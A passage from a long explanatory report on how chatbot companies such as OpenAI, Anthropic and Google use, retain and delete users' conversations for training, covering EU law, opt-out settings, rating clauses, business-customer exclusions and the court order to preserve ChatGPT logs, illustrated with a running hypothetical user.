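The Digital Markets Act of 2022 further restricts the largest platforms, which the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers include Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Under Article 5(2), a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with personal data from its other services unless the user has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. It can't rely on legitimate interest instead. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper must wait a year before asking again for the same purpose.

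Google Search is a designated service, so Google would need Ruth's consent to link her searches about tremors to her Gemini conversation and train on the two together. The limit would not apply to training on the Gemini conversation alone, because no data would be combined. It also does little to restrain a company whose only product is a chatbot.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne interpreted the rule narrowly in its 2025 decision on Meta. It took the preliminary view that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set did not count as combining data, because Meta was not linking any particular user's posts across the two services. On that reading, a gatekeeper could put data from all its services into the same model without asking users for consent, provided it did not first match the records to individuals. The court acknowledged that there was no case law on the point,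 and it had no time to consult the Commission because the proceedings were urgent.

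## Opt-out settings and the terms behind them

In the United States, a company can usually train on chats if it describes the practice accurately. In Europe, its legal case for doing so is stronger if users can opt out. Whether a company meets either condition depends on what its opt-out setting does, which varies between companies.

ChatGPT has a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone" under Settings > Data Controls. It is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so paying for a personal subscription doesn't make the default more private. Anthropic also applies one policy to its free and paid personal plans.

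| Company | Default | Way to opt out | Older chats | Ratings | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | On | Data Controls, or a request through the privacy portal | Opt-out covers new conversations only | Outside the opt-out | September 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | On | Privacy Settings | Left out of the 2025 change unless resumed | Outside the opt-out | October 2025 |
| Google (Gemini) | On | A setting exists | Not reported | Used for training; effect of opting out not reported | May 2025 |
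| Meta (Meta AI) | On | No clear route in its policies | Not reported | Not specified | May 2025 |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | On | An opt-out exists | Not reported | Not specified | May 2025 |

The last three rows are based on the study by King and colleagues, which did not cover xAI, the maker of Grok. The study's summary table lists Google as offering a clear way to opt out, but its text groups Google with Meta as offering none. The table is probably right, because Google's privacy notice describes a setting that stops training. These rows are also the oldest. Barrett's report from September 2026 suggests that most of the defaults still hold, but other details may have changed.

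### What the switch covers

When a user turns training off, OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations from training. If a user told ChatGPT about her father's symptoms in March and turned training off in June, OpenAI could still train on the March conversation. She could delete that chat, but that would not undo any training already done on it.

The switch also covers more than what she types. Steffen Zahn writes in *ChatGPT*, an August 2026 Notebookcheck guide, that OpenAI may train on information from connected apps, such as Gmail, while the switch is on. If Ruth had linked her email, a message from Denis's doctor could become training data.

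OpenAI has separate controls for voice mode and for Codex, its coding agent. The Codex control covers training on a user's full working environment, and neither the ChatGPT switch nor a request through the privacy portal changes it.

OpenAI now lets users keep their chat history when they opt out of training. Opting out in the settings once meant losing that history, as the technology site Beebom reported. Li (2025), in *ChatGPT forces users to compromise on privacy*, nevertheless criticised the company for linking privacy to reduced functionality and making the more flexible control hard to find. The first criticism still applies to Temporary Chat, which keeps a conversation out of training but also out of the user's history. Ruth could use it to ask about her father's driving, but she couldn't return to the conversation a week later.

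At the largest platforms, a chatbot setting may cover only part of what the company collects. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* reported in August 2026 that Google would train on photos and other material people upload through Search unless they opted out. Meta said in 2025 that it trained on posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not on private messages. Microsoft listed Bing, the news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements among its sources of training data.

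The legal status of an opt-out also depends on where the company states it. OpenAI's terms of use for the EU included an opt-out in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. A user who opted out could therefore argue that later training on their chats breached the contract. That argument is harder to make if the opt-out appears only on a help page, which the company can rewrite at any time.

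### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had explicitly opted in. It announced the end of that policy on 28 August. New users would choose at sign-up whether to allow training. Existing users would see a pop-up window asking them to accept new terms and showing the training setting, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). The setting was already on. The law firm Goldfarb told its clients that people who didn't want their chats used had to opt out (*Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025).

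Users initially had until 28 September to decide whether to allow training on their chats. Anthropic later moved the deadline to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After the deadline, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude. They could refuse and still use it, with their chats stored for 30 days as before. Agreeing extended the storage period to five years.

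The change applied only to new or resumed chats and coding sessions. This spared people the retroactive change that the FTC has warned companies about, except perhaps in chats they resumed. If Ruth had discussed Denis with Claude in July and added one line to the same chat in November, the July messages would apparently have come under the new terms too, because Anthropic made no exception for them. She could have avoided this by starting a new chat, but few people would think to do that.

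Anthropic gave two main reasons. Users' data would make its systems for detecting scams and abuse more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations, and it would help later models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The argument about false alarms is good, because a company can't easily invent the full range of harmless messages that its filters might flag. The argument about reasoning is weaker, since developers can often check the answers to such tasks without users' data.

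Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that Anthropic also cited a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society". That interest is too broad to help the company much with the European test of necessity.

Critics focused on the default setting. The research firm EMARKETER wrote that Anthropic had put the burden on users, who might feel misled if they accepted the terms without realising how long the company would keep their data. Some Reddit users said the change was making them reconsider using Claude. According to King and colleagues, the change meant that none of the six developers they studied still asked users for permission first.

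Anthropic was going to require an answer from every existing user anyway, so it could have offered two equally prominent buttons. Instead, it turned the training switch on in advance. This made a difference only for people who pressed "accept" without deciding about training, and it counted all of them as agreeing. Anthropic has responded that users are always in control of the setting, and it repeated in July 2026 that they can control whether it trains on their conversations. That is true of anyone who read the pop-up, but it doesn't explain why the switch was already on.

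### When a rating overrides the setting

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down can send the whole conversation into training even if the user has turned training off. Notebookcheck describes this as the only documented way for a complete ChatGPT conversation to enter training while the setting is off, and adds that conversations with customer support work similarly.

OpenAI has published two pages titled *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The version in its help centre contains the clause about ratings. The version on its main website, dated 13 March 2026, contains the same promise about new conversations but doesn't mention ratings. Someone who read only the second page would reasonably conclude that opting out was enough to keep all their new conversations out of training.

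There is a sensible case for the clause. The company can't use a thumbs-down unless it can see what the user disliked, and a user who gives one presumably wants the problem fixed.

Suppose Ruth turned training off before she asked about her father. Twenty messages later, she presses thumbs-down on the advice about driving. The company treats this as an exception to her opt-out and can then train on the conversation, including the photograph of Denis's prescription. She would expect the company to learn that the answer was unhelpful, and she might expect an employee to read it. She would hardly expect to have released the photograph, because she had already refused to allow training.

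For users who have opted out, OpenAI could submit only the rated exchange or ask them to confirm that they want to send the rest. It would keep most of the benefit because neither change would affect anyone else. The present rule may also reduce the feedback OpenAI receives. Zahn advises readers to leave the thumbs buttons alone, and privacy-conscious users who follow that advice stop reporting bad answers.

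### How hard it is to find the terms

The rating clause is an example of a wider problem that King and colleagues documented. They studied Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because all six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market.

For each company, the researchers began with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to documents about the chatbot. They then opened accounts and collected whatever the company showed them at sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. They labelled passages by the practice described, such as training on uploaded files or sharing data with third parties. The labels came mainly from California's privacy law, with some from the GDPR, and the researchers added new ones for AI training. A second team member reviewed each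 person's labels. They did the work by hand because they didn't trust language models to do it accurately.

In nearly every case, they found practices in the secondary documents that the main policy left out. OpenAI's position was spread across six documents. Most companies emailed customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not to the secondary documents, so a user could read every notice they received and still miss a new rule about training.

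Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training and said that it removed names, addresses and sensitive personal data from chats before training on them. It also excluded signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in.

The study is better evidence about the companies' policies than about their practices. Policies often say "may", and the researchers assume that a company trains on chats unless its policy rules that out. That is a fair assumption, because companies have little reason to reserve a right they don't want, but it doesn't show how many chats a company uses or how well its filters work. The sample is small, and the findings cover a single month, except for those on Anthropic's change. The researchers also had trouble with the policies' wording. Their text lists Google among the companies that may train on uploaded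 images, but their table lists Google as ruling it out.

### How much the default decides

King and colleagues argue that most people leave defaults alone, especially when the setting controls something they can't see, such as where their data goes. They cite Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's work on how the presentation of a choice affects what people choose. They also object to ChatGPT's label, "Improve the model for everyone," which presents training as a contribution to the public. They call this guilt-shaming because a person who refuses appears to be letting other users down. A label such as "Train on my chats" would describe the same setting without implying this.

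This is good reason to expect that an opt-out rule covers many people who never made a decision, but it doesn't show how many. The study gives no opt-out rate for any chatbot, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives one on the pages that explain their settings.

Anthropic is unusually able to measure the effect of the default, because it has offered the same product under both opt-in and opt-out rules. If 10% of its users had turned training on under the old policy and 70% had left it on under the new one, then up to 60% of users would have given an answer that depended on how the company asked. Comparing the actual percentages would provide much better evidence than an analogy with pensions or organ donation, although the comparison would be imperfect because the pop-up also drew attention to a choice that some people had never noticed. The company's announcement doesn't include either percentage.

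People can also leave a default alone because they don't know it exists. Canadian regulators examined this in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026). Between November 2023 and May 2024, investigators tested ChatGPT as ordinary users would. They saw a warning not to share sensitive information, with a note that OpenAI might use chats for training. It appeared once, when they created an account. People without an account saw it only after sending a first message and receiving a reply, so they could already have shared sensitive information by then.

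OpenAI argued that users had given implied consent by choosing to type their information into the service after it had explained its practices. The federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators rejected this and found that the company had needed express consent, because the chats involved sensitive information or a use that people couldn't reasonably have expected. The finding covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since retired, but the reasoning would apply to any chatbot that relies on one brief warning.

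### Reports that the switch turned itself back on

In September 2026, some ChatGPT users complained that their opt-outs had not lasted. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on The AI Downside, an anonymous website critical of AI, traces two disputes that soon became mixed together.

On 9 September, the developer Edoardo Contente questioned whether a single opt-out is enough. He argued that because OpenAI offered both a switch and a privacy portal, it looked as if the company could train on the chats of someone who had used only one of them. Thomas Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that this was "flatly false" and that either route works independently. The company's documentation supports Sottiaux on ChatGPT. Contente's confusion is understandable, though, because the two routes have not always had the same effect on OpenAI's other products. In March 2026, a portal request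 also covered Sora, OpenAI's video generator, while the switch in ChatGPT did not.

The other dispute began with a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The poster had turned training off, had "made a careful note" of when, and later found it on again. Others reported the same thing, including one who had turned the setting off the week before and another who found it back on after resubscribing and updating the app. But several people, notably in the EU, replied that theirs had stayed off for months or years. An OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but didn't explain the reports.

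These accounts can't establish how common the problem was, or even that it occurred. People misremember settings, and those whose switch stayed off had less reason to post. There is no evidence that OpenAI reset anything on purpose. One guess is that a fault appears when a subscription lapses or an account changes plan, which would explain why only some users reported the problem.

Even an accidental reset would matter, because opting out covers only new conversations. If Ruth's switch turned itself on and she noticed three weeks later, turning it off again would not protect her conversations from those three weeks. She would also have no way to prove what had happened. OpenAI could settle most such disputes, and spare users from having to keep checking the setting, by showing them a dated history of changes to it and emailing them whenever it changes.

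### Asking for volunteers

King and colleagues recommend that lawmakers require developers to ask users before training on their chats. Anthropic's earlier policy shows that a company can run a major chatbot this way. Anthropic later dropped that policy, which suggests that users who opted in were not supplying as much data as it wanted.

Companies already ask for permission in narrower settings. Anthropic's privacy policy of July 2026 describes the data it collects from people who choose to take part in its studies, surveys and interviews. OpenAI doesn't train on data from customers of its API, the service through which developers build on its models, unless they opt in. OpenAI says eligible customers who share their inputs and outputs receive free daily tokens, the units in which it measures use. These tokens apply only to shared traffic and don't cover fine-tuned models or tool use.

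That arrangement is clearer than a default, because the customer knows the data has value and can turn the offer down. A chatbot company could offer individuals something similar, such as a higher usage limit in return for their chats. WildChat's users made a similar trade, sharing their logs for free access.

Paying by volume would suit a chatbot less well than an API. Only a minority of messages contain useful feedback, and rewarding quantity would encourage people to generate conversations just for the money. A company could instead pay for individual conversations and let people review each one before sending it. Ruth might share the exchange about the letter, with her father's name removed, and withhold the one about his driving.

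Reviewing chats takes time, so such a programme would collect far fewer of them than a setting that is on by default. It would also leave Denis dependent on his daughter's judgement, since she could sell a conversation about his illness without asking him.

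## Why business customers' data is left out

If Ruth had used her employer's chatbot account instead of her own, her personal training setting wouldn't have mattered, because OpenAI and Anthropic leave business customers' chats out of training by default. The main reasons are data protection law and the need to protect business customers' secrets.

### The developer as processor

Suppose Ruth works for a law firm in Cork. A brewery asks the firm to review a supply contract, and Ruth pastes it into the firm's chatbot to find out how much notice the brewery must give to end the contract. The contract names the two people who signed it, so it contains personal data.

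The firm is the controller because it decided to use the data for legal advice, and the chatbot company is its processor. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract between them under which the processor acts only on the controller's documented instructions. OpenAI's contract is a data processing addendum (OpenAI, 2025), in force since January 2026, that limits the company's use of customers' personal data to delivering the service. The firm needs a legal basis for the review, but OpenAI doesn't need a separate one to answer Ruth's question.

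If OpenAI trained a general model on the contract, it would be using the contract for its own purpose, to improve a product it sells to everyone. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purpose and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. OpenAI would then need its own legal basis and would generally have to inform the two signatories. The firm would also have to justify passing the signatories' data to a second controller.

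The firm probably couldn't solve this by instructing OpenAI to train, because the purpose would still be OpenAI's. But a developer can remain a processor when it trains a model for one customer alone, because the customer chooses the purpose. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, for example, allow customers to have a model fine-tuned on their data if the training is solely for their own use of the service.

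### Secrets that customers must keep

The GDPR doesn't protect the price a brewery pays for malt, because a price isn't personal data. The price may be a trade secret, but EU law protects trade secrets only if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. Letting its lawyer's software supplier train a model on the malt contract would weaken the brewery's claim that it took those steps, even if the model never repeated the price.

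Developers therefore promise confidentiality as well as data protection. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* classify a customer's inputs and outputs as confidential and state that Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content". Where the law allows, the terms also limit what a customer can recover if Anthropic breaks this promise. They exclude lost profits and cap most damages at the fees paid in the previous twelve months. For a small law firm, those fees could be far less than a client's secret is worth. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement has a similar cap but lifts it for wilful misconduct, which might cover deliberate training in breach of the contract.

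Lawyers and doctors owe duties of confidentiality that a software contract can't remove. In the United States, a hospital needs a special agreement before a supplier handles patients' records, and OpenAI bars business customers from entering such records without one. These protections depend on who holds the information. If a doctor entered a patient's symptoms into a business account, the developer would not train on them by default, but it could train on the same symptoms if the patient's daughter typed them into her free account.

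### The terms and their exceptions

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists the products whose data OpenAI does not train on by default. They include the API, which OpenAI says it has excluded since 1 March 2023. Anthropic has a similar rule for its commercial products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Left out by default | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu, for Healthcare and for Teachers; the API | Claude for Work, Claude Gov and the API |
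| How an organisation opts in | An owner turns on sharing for some or all API projects | It joins the Development Partner Program |
| Employees' ratings | Off by default in the API's testing page | On unless an owner turns them off |
| Logs kept for safety | Up to 30 days by default for the API | At least 30 days by default for its strongest models |
| Zero retention | For approved API customers | For eligible customers; temporary for the strongest models |

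Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, cloud services that host the model. For most models, Anthropic has no access to what customers type there, so it can't train on it. What Amazon or Google may do with the data depends on their contracts with the customer.

According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, API customers who share their data can get up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and up to 10 million on smaller ones. Organisations that share their evaluations, the tests they use to judge a model's answers, can run up to seven a week for free. They must confirm that they have the necessary permissions and should leave out sensitive, confidential or proprietary information, which for a law firm would be most of its work.

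The free tokens are also hard to reconcile with the data processing addendum, in which OpenAI promises not to give customers anything of value in exchange for personal data it processes for them. The promise is meant to avoid a "sale" under American privacy laws. OpenAI could argue that the addendum doesn't cover shared traffic, but then it would no longer be acting as a processor for that traffic.

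### A thumbs-down on a client's contract

Suppose the firm uses Claude on a Team plan. Claude quotes a clause from the brewery's contract and tells Ruth that ending the contract takes 30 days' notice. She sees that the clause covers late payment and that the correct notice period is 90 days, so she presses thumbs-down.

Unless an owner of the firm's plan has turned ratings off, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation, as with a personal account, and stores it for up to five years. It removes the link to Ruth's and the firm's account numbers, but the brewery's name remains in the text she pasted. If Claude had read the contract through a connection to Google Drive, the feedback would have excluded the raw file, but presumably not the clause quoted in the reply.

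It is hard to say who could have agreed to this, and no single click could supply all the permissions needed. Ruth can consent only to the use of her own data. The firm controls the rating button, but it received the contract so that it could give advice, and it must keep the contract confidential. The brewery could release the firm from that duty, but its supplier may also be entitled to confidentiality. Each signatory could consent to the use of their own name, but not to the disclosure of either company's prices.

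The firm could also argue that its contract with Anthropic forbids the training. The commercial terms let Anthropic use "feedback", but the ban on training on customer content has no exception for rated conversations. The service terms expressly make an exception for the Development Partner Program but not for ratings. Only a help page extends feedback to the entire conversation. The firm could therefore argue that Ruth's feedback was only her thumbs-down and any comment she added, and that the brewery's contract remained protected. Anthropic could reply that the firm left the button on and its employee chose to use it.

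The answer could determine who pays if the brewery sues. The commercial terms require customers to cover Anthropic's losses from claims about their inputs, except to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's breach.

The firm can avoid the problem by turning off ratings, but then Anthropic never learns about the mistake. Sending only the rated exchange would still reveal the clause, but a form could send just the rating and a short explanation. Ruth could write that Claude had confused the deadline for late payment with the notice period for ending the contract, without revealing anything about the brewery.

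### Why employees can seldom consent

The firm might instead ask its staff to consent to training on their chats. The EDPB would accept that consent only if refusing did the staff no harm. In an example from its 2020 guidelines, a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere in the building during filming.

It is harder to make refusal that harmless with chatbot logs. The logs can show what an employee didn't know and how often they needed help, so someone who refuses to share them may seem to be hiding poor work. If the firm receives free tokens for sharing, it also has a financial reason to want everyone to agree. Anthropic makes customers on its Team and Enterprise plans responsible for obtaining any user consent the law requires, but this doesn't make an employee's consent to their employer valid.

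Microsoft employees have already supplied training data for Copilot, the coding assistant made by Microsoft-owned GitHub. In March 2026, GitHub reported that training on Microsoft employees' interactions had raised the acceptance rate for suggestions in multiple languages, though it gave no figures. It planned to add its own employees' data. In the announcement, GitHub didn't say whether employees could refuse. In Europe, the two companies would probably need a legal basis other than consent.

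### Safety logs and zero retention

A developer that doesn't train on business data may still store it. OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Approved customers can get zero data retention, which means OpenAI doesn't keep their prompts or replies after processing them. This protects customers better than a promise not to train, because a developer can't later decide to train on data it no longer has. Customers with zero retention can't join OpenAI's data-sharing programme.

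Even these agreements have exceptions. If OpenAI's software flags an image as possible child sexual abuse, OpenAI keeps it for manual review. OpenAI may also keep and manually review content that its classifiers flag, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks and it has first notified the customer in writing.

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it required 30-day data retention for Claude Fable 5, including for customers who used the model through another company's cloud. It argued that some misuse is visible only across many requests. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Microsoft restricted its own internal use of the new models and that regulated firms could not adopt them.

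Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that if Anthropic stored the data, some firms would have to notify all their own customers and update their contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. These obligations explain the firms' difficulty more convincingly than the GDPR, which Willing partly blames, because the GDPR doesn't forbid a processor from keeping data for 30 days.

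Both developers have since looked for ways to monitor use without holding readable logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, describes automated checks on logs that stay on the customer's infrastructure. About two weeks later, Anthropic announced a similar system that sends alerts to the customer's staff. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention for internal use. For everyone else, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a 30-day minimum retention period in November.

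Anthropic denies that it introduced retention to train on the data, and its ban on training "models" has no exception for safety classifiers. OpenAI's position is less clear, because its business agreement allows it to use content to "prevent abuse" but not to improve its services unless the customer explicitly agrees. An abuse classifier trained on customers' chats could arguably fall under either clause.

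### Work on personal accounts, in schools and in code

The exclusion generally depends on the type of account, so confidential work loses its protection when an employee uses a personal account. If Ruth had pasted the brewery's contract into her own ChatGPT Plus account, OpenAI could have trained on it unless she had opted out. The firm would also have had no data processing contract with OpenAI for that use.

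Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars people working on the university's code from using personal Copilot plans unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

Teachers can get data protection similar to what business customers get without their school buying anything. Under OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms* (2026), OpenAI may not use content from ChatGPT for Teachers to improve its services, although it may use feedback without restriction. Student data belongs to the school. But the teacher must have the school's authority to accept the terms, and may accept them without noticing this requirement. The terms also don't cover an essay that a pupil pastes into a personal account.

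Coding assistants make business data even harder to separate from consumer data, because many people write code for an employer or a client on a personal plan. On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on interactions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless users opted out. The data includes prompts, suggestions that users accept or change, the code around the cursor, file names and ratings. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) names legitimate interest as its legal basis in Europe and the UK. GitHub may share the data with Microsoft, but not with outside model developers for their own training.

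The change doesn't apply to Copilot Business or Enterprise. It also doesn't apply to students and teachers who get Pro for free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. GitHub excludes interactions from code repositories that belong to enterprise customers, too. This is better than a rule based only on the account, because it can protect an employer whose programmer uses a personal plan.

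The exclusion of business data may not protect a small client without an enterprise account. GitHub doesn't train on code stored in private repositories (code "at rest"). But if a freelancer on Copilot Pro opens a client's private code and asks for help, GitHub may train on the snippets that Copilot processes. A freelancer who worked through the whole program this way could expose much of it, and the client would have to rely on the freelancer to opt out. In ChatGPT Business, by contrast, the exclusion also covers work with Codex.

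### Replacing professionals' data

Excluding business customers' data removes some of the most useful interaction logs. Ruth's correction shows which clause Claude misread, and a lawyer's edits to a long draft can show dozens of such mistakes in context. Business logs also include sessions in which agents work for hours on a company's own code or documents, where an early error may show up only near the end. Consumers' chats contain professional work too, but a developer can't easily tell whether the person correcting a reply is an expert.

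Developers can buy a substitute for business customers' data by paying lawyers, for example, to write fictional contracts, set questions about them and correct a model's answers. The developer then has clear rights to the material and knows the lawyers' level of expertise. However, an invented contract is likely to have fewer missing schedules and contradictory amendments than a real one, and the lawyer has no client waiting for the result. OpenAI lists public information from the internet, data from partnerships, and material that its researchers provide or generate among its training sources.

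Partner programmes can give developers examples of real work. Organisations that join Anthropic's Development Partner Program allow Anthropic to train on what they submit. OpenAI's offer to customers who share their evaluations may be particularly valuable, because an evaluation can show what professionals consider a good answer, not just how they reacted to a bad one. But companies can share only what they have the right to share, so these programmes are least likely to include the confidential work that developers find hardest to imitate.

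## Retention, deletion and what a trained model keeps

Some of OpenAI's business customers can get an agreement that the company won't store their prompts. Consumers can't, so their privacy depends partly on how long a company keeps their chats and what happens when they ask it to delete them.

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form for only as long as its purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed period, so the company has to justify one for each purpose. It needs to keep Ruth's conversation about her father in her chat history for as long as she may want to return to it, but it may want to keep the conversation for years to train models.

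Developers have practical reasons to keep logs. A chat from March may not be used until a training run months later, unless the developer retrains every few hours, as Cursor does. A developer that changes its alignment objective may also want to reassess old logs by the new standard. Original data is also needed for audits. The EDPB expects developers to test whether a model repeats its training text, and a tester can recognise Ruth's letter in a reply only by comparing it with a stored copy.

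These reasons justify keeping the data used to train a model, but not every log that could have been used. Old feedback also loses value, because a thumbs-down from four years ago is about a model that the company has probably retired.

### How long companies keep chats

The retention periods below for Claude come from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and those for ChatGPT mainly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. The figures for Gemini are older and come from *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), which collected them from Google's policies in autumn 2025.

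| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat the user keeps | No fixed period | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default |
| Chat the user deletes | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Up to 2 months, and up to 6 in backups |
| Copy for training or human review | Up to 5 years | Not reported | Up to 3 years |
| Chat the user rates | 5 years | Not reported | Up to 3 years |
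| Chat flagged for misuse | Up to 2 years, and 7 for the classifier's scores | As long as security or the law requires | Up to 3 years |

Anthropic's 30-day period starts when the user deletes a chat. The five-year period applies to de-identified copies in its training systems, if the user has allowed training. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic said the longer period would better support model development and safety improvements. That explains why 30 days might be too short, but not why the company needs five years rather than two.

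The same change cut the retention period for ratings to five years. In 2024, Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data* listed a ten-year retention period for feedback. Five years is still a long time to keep a conversation that the user may have refused to release for training. Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but it also keeps the data associated with a rating for five years. Its retention page doesn't explain which rule takes precedence if Ruth rates a chat and then deletes it.

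Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read or annotated, even after the user deletes their activity. Ruth could clear her Gemini history and reasonably believe that the photograph of her father's prescription was gone, but if reviewers had seen the chat, Google could keep a copy for up to three years.

### A court order against deletion

A lawsuit, as well as a company's own policy, can keep a deleted chat in storage. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its articles, and other publishers brought similar cases. In January 2025 the publishers asked a federal court in New York to stop OpenAI from deleting ChatGPT logs, which they wanted as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their work.

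Ona Wang, the magistrate judge overseeing the evidence, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve every chat, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise those that users wanted to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't said it would keep them. Wang's *Order* (2025), dated 13 May, directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

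The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero data retention. Those API customers were unaffected because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

At this stage, the American court order also covered European users. If Ruth had deleted her conversation in June 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it in a separate store, despite its promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. The GDPR allows a company to refuse erasure when EU or member state law requires it to keep the data, but an American court order does not meet that condition. OpenAI could have relied instead on the exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. At the time, it said only that it had to follow the law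 and was challenging the demand.

District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the challenge in June and left the order in place. He accepted as a "permissible inference" that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports. Some users may well have done so, but the order also applied to everyone who had deleted a chat because it was about an illness or a divorce.

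OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had listed, regardless of where the users were.

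OpenAI said in October 2025 that the remaining data came from April to September of that year. The data starts before the order, presumably because chats that users deleted in April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived. Only a small legal and security team could open the data, and the company could use it only to meet legal obligations. The order therefore delayed deletion but did not permit OpenAI to train on the saved data.

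### Twenty million chats

The publishers also asked to read 120 million of the logged conversations, and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million with identifying details removed. In October 2025 OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million, and Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026.

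Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the courts' reasoning. Unrelated chats could matter because OpenAI's fair use defence depended on how people use ChatGPT in general. The judges thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order limiting access were enough to protect users. Stein also noted that, unlike people whose phone calls investigators had secretly recorded, users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily, which is true of Ruth but not of Denis.

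The publishers' original request covered chats from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample appears to come from logs that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. People who never deleted anything were exposed too. Anthropic also agreed to produce five million of its users' conversations in another case, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*.

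In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected books and articles (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). In July the publishers, filing as the News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to penalise OpenAI, partly for deleting logs after the preservation order. They allege that OpenAI had to replace over a million of the 20 million sampled chats because it had let the originals disappear. OpenAI says it complied with the order to produce the sample. By early November the parties were waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

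If the publishers' allegation is right, OpenAI deleted some chats that users had asked it to delete, in breach of a court order, while telling users that it had to keep them. That would be awkward for both sides' public positions. Users have no way to check whether their chats were deleted or kept.

OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days always had an exception for legal requirements. A newspaper's copyright claim triggered that exception for almost every consumer at once, which few people would have expected. Longer retention makes such an order more intrusive, because a company that stores chats for five years may have to preserve or hand over five years of them. Deleting logs early is the better protection, although in this case it protected only data deleted before the court order.

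### Following one deletion request

Suppose Ruth tells a company's chatbot about her father's symptoms in March, and the company trains a model in May. In June, she asks the company to erase the conversation.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives users the right to have their personal data erased in several situations, for example if the company no longer needs the data, if they have withdrawn consent or successfully objected, or if the company has used the data unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond to a request. Other people mentioned in a user's chats have the same right to request erasure of the information about them.

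The raw log is the easiest part to delete. When Ruth deletes a chat, it disappears from her account at once and from the company's systems within a few weeks. But other copies may exist. In the New York Times case, the News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI held a separate collection of 78 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI told the court that these were copies of chats already in its main logs. If one of those chats had been Ruth's, deleting the original would not necessarily have deleted the copy.

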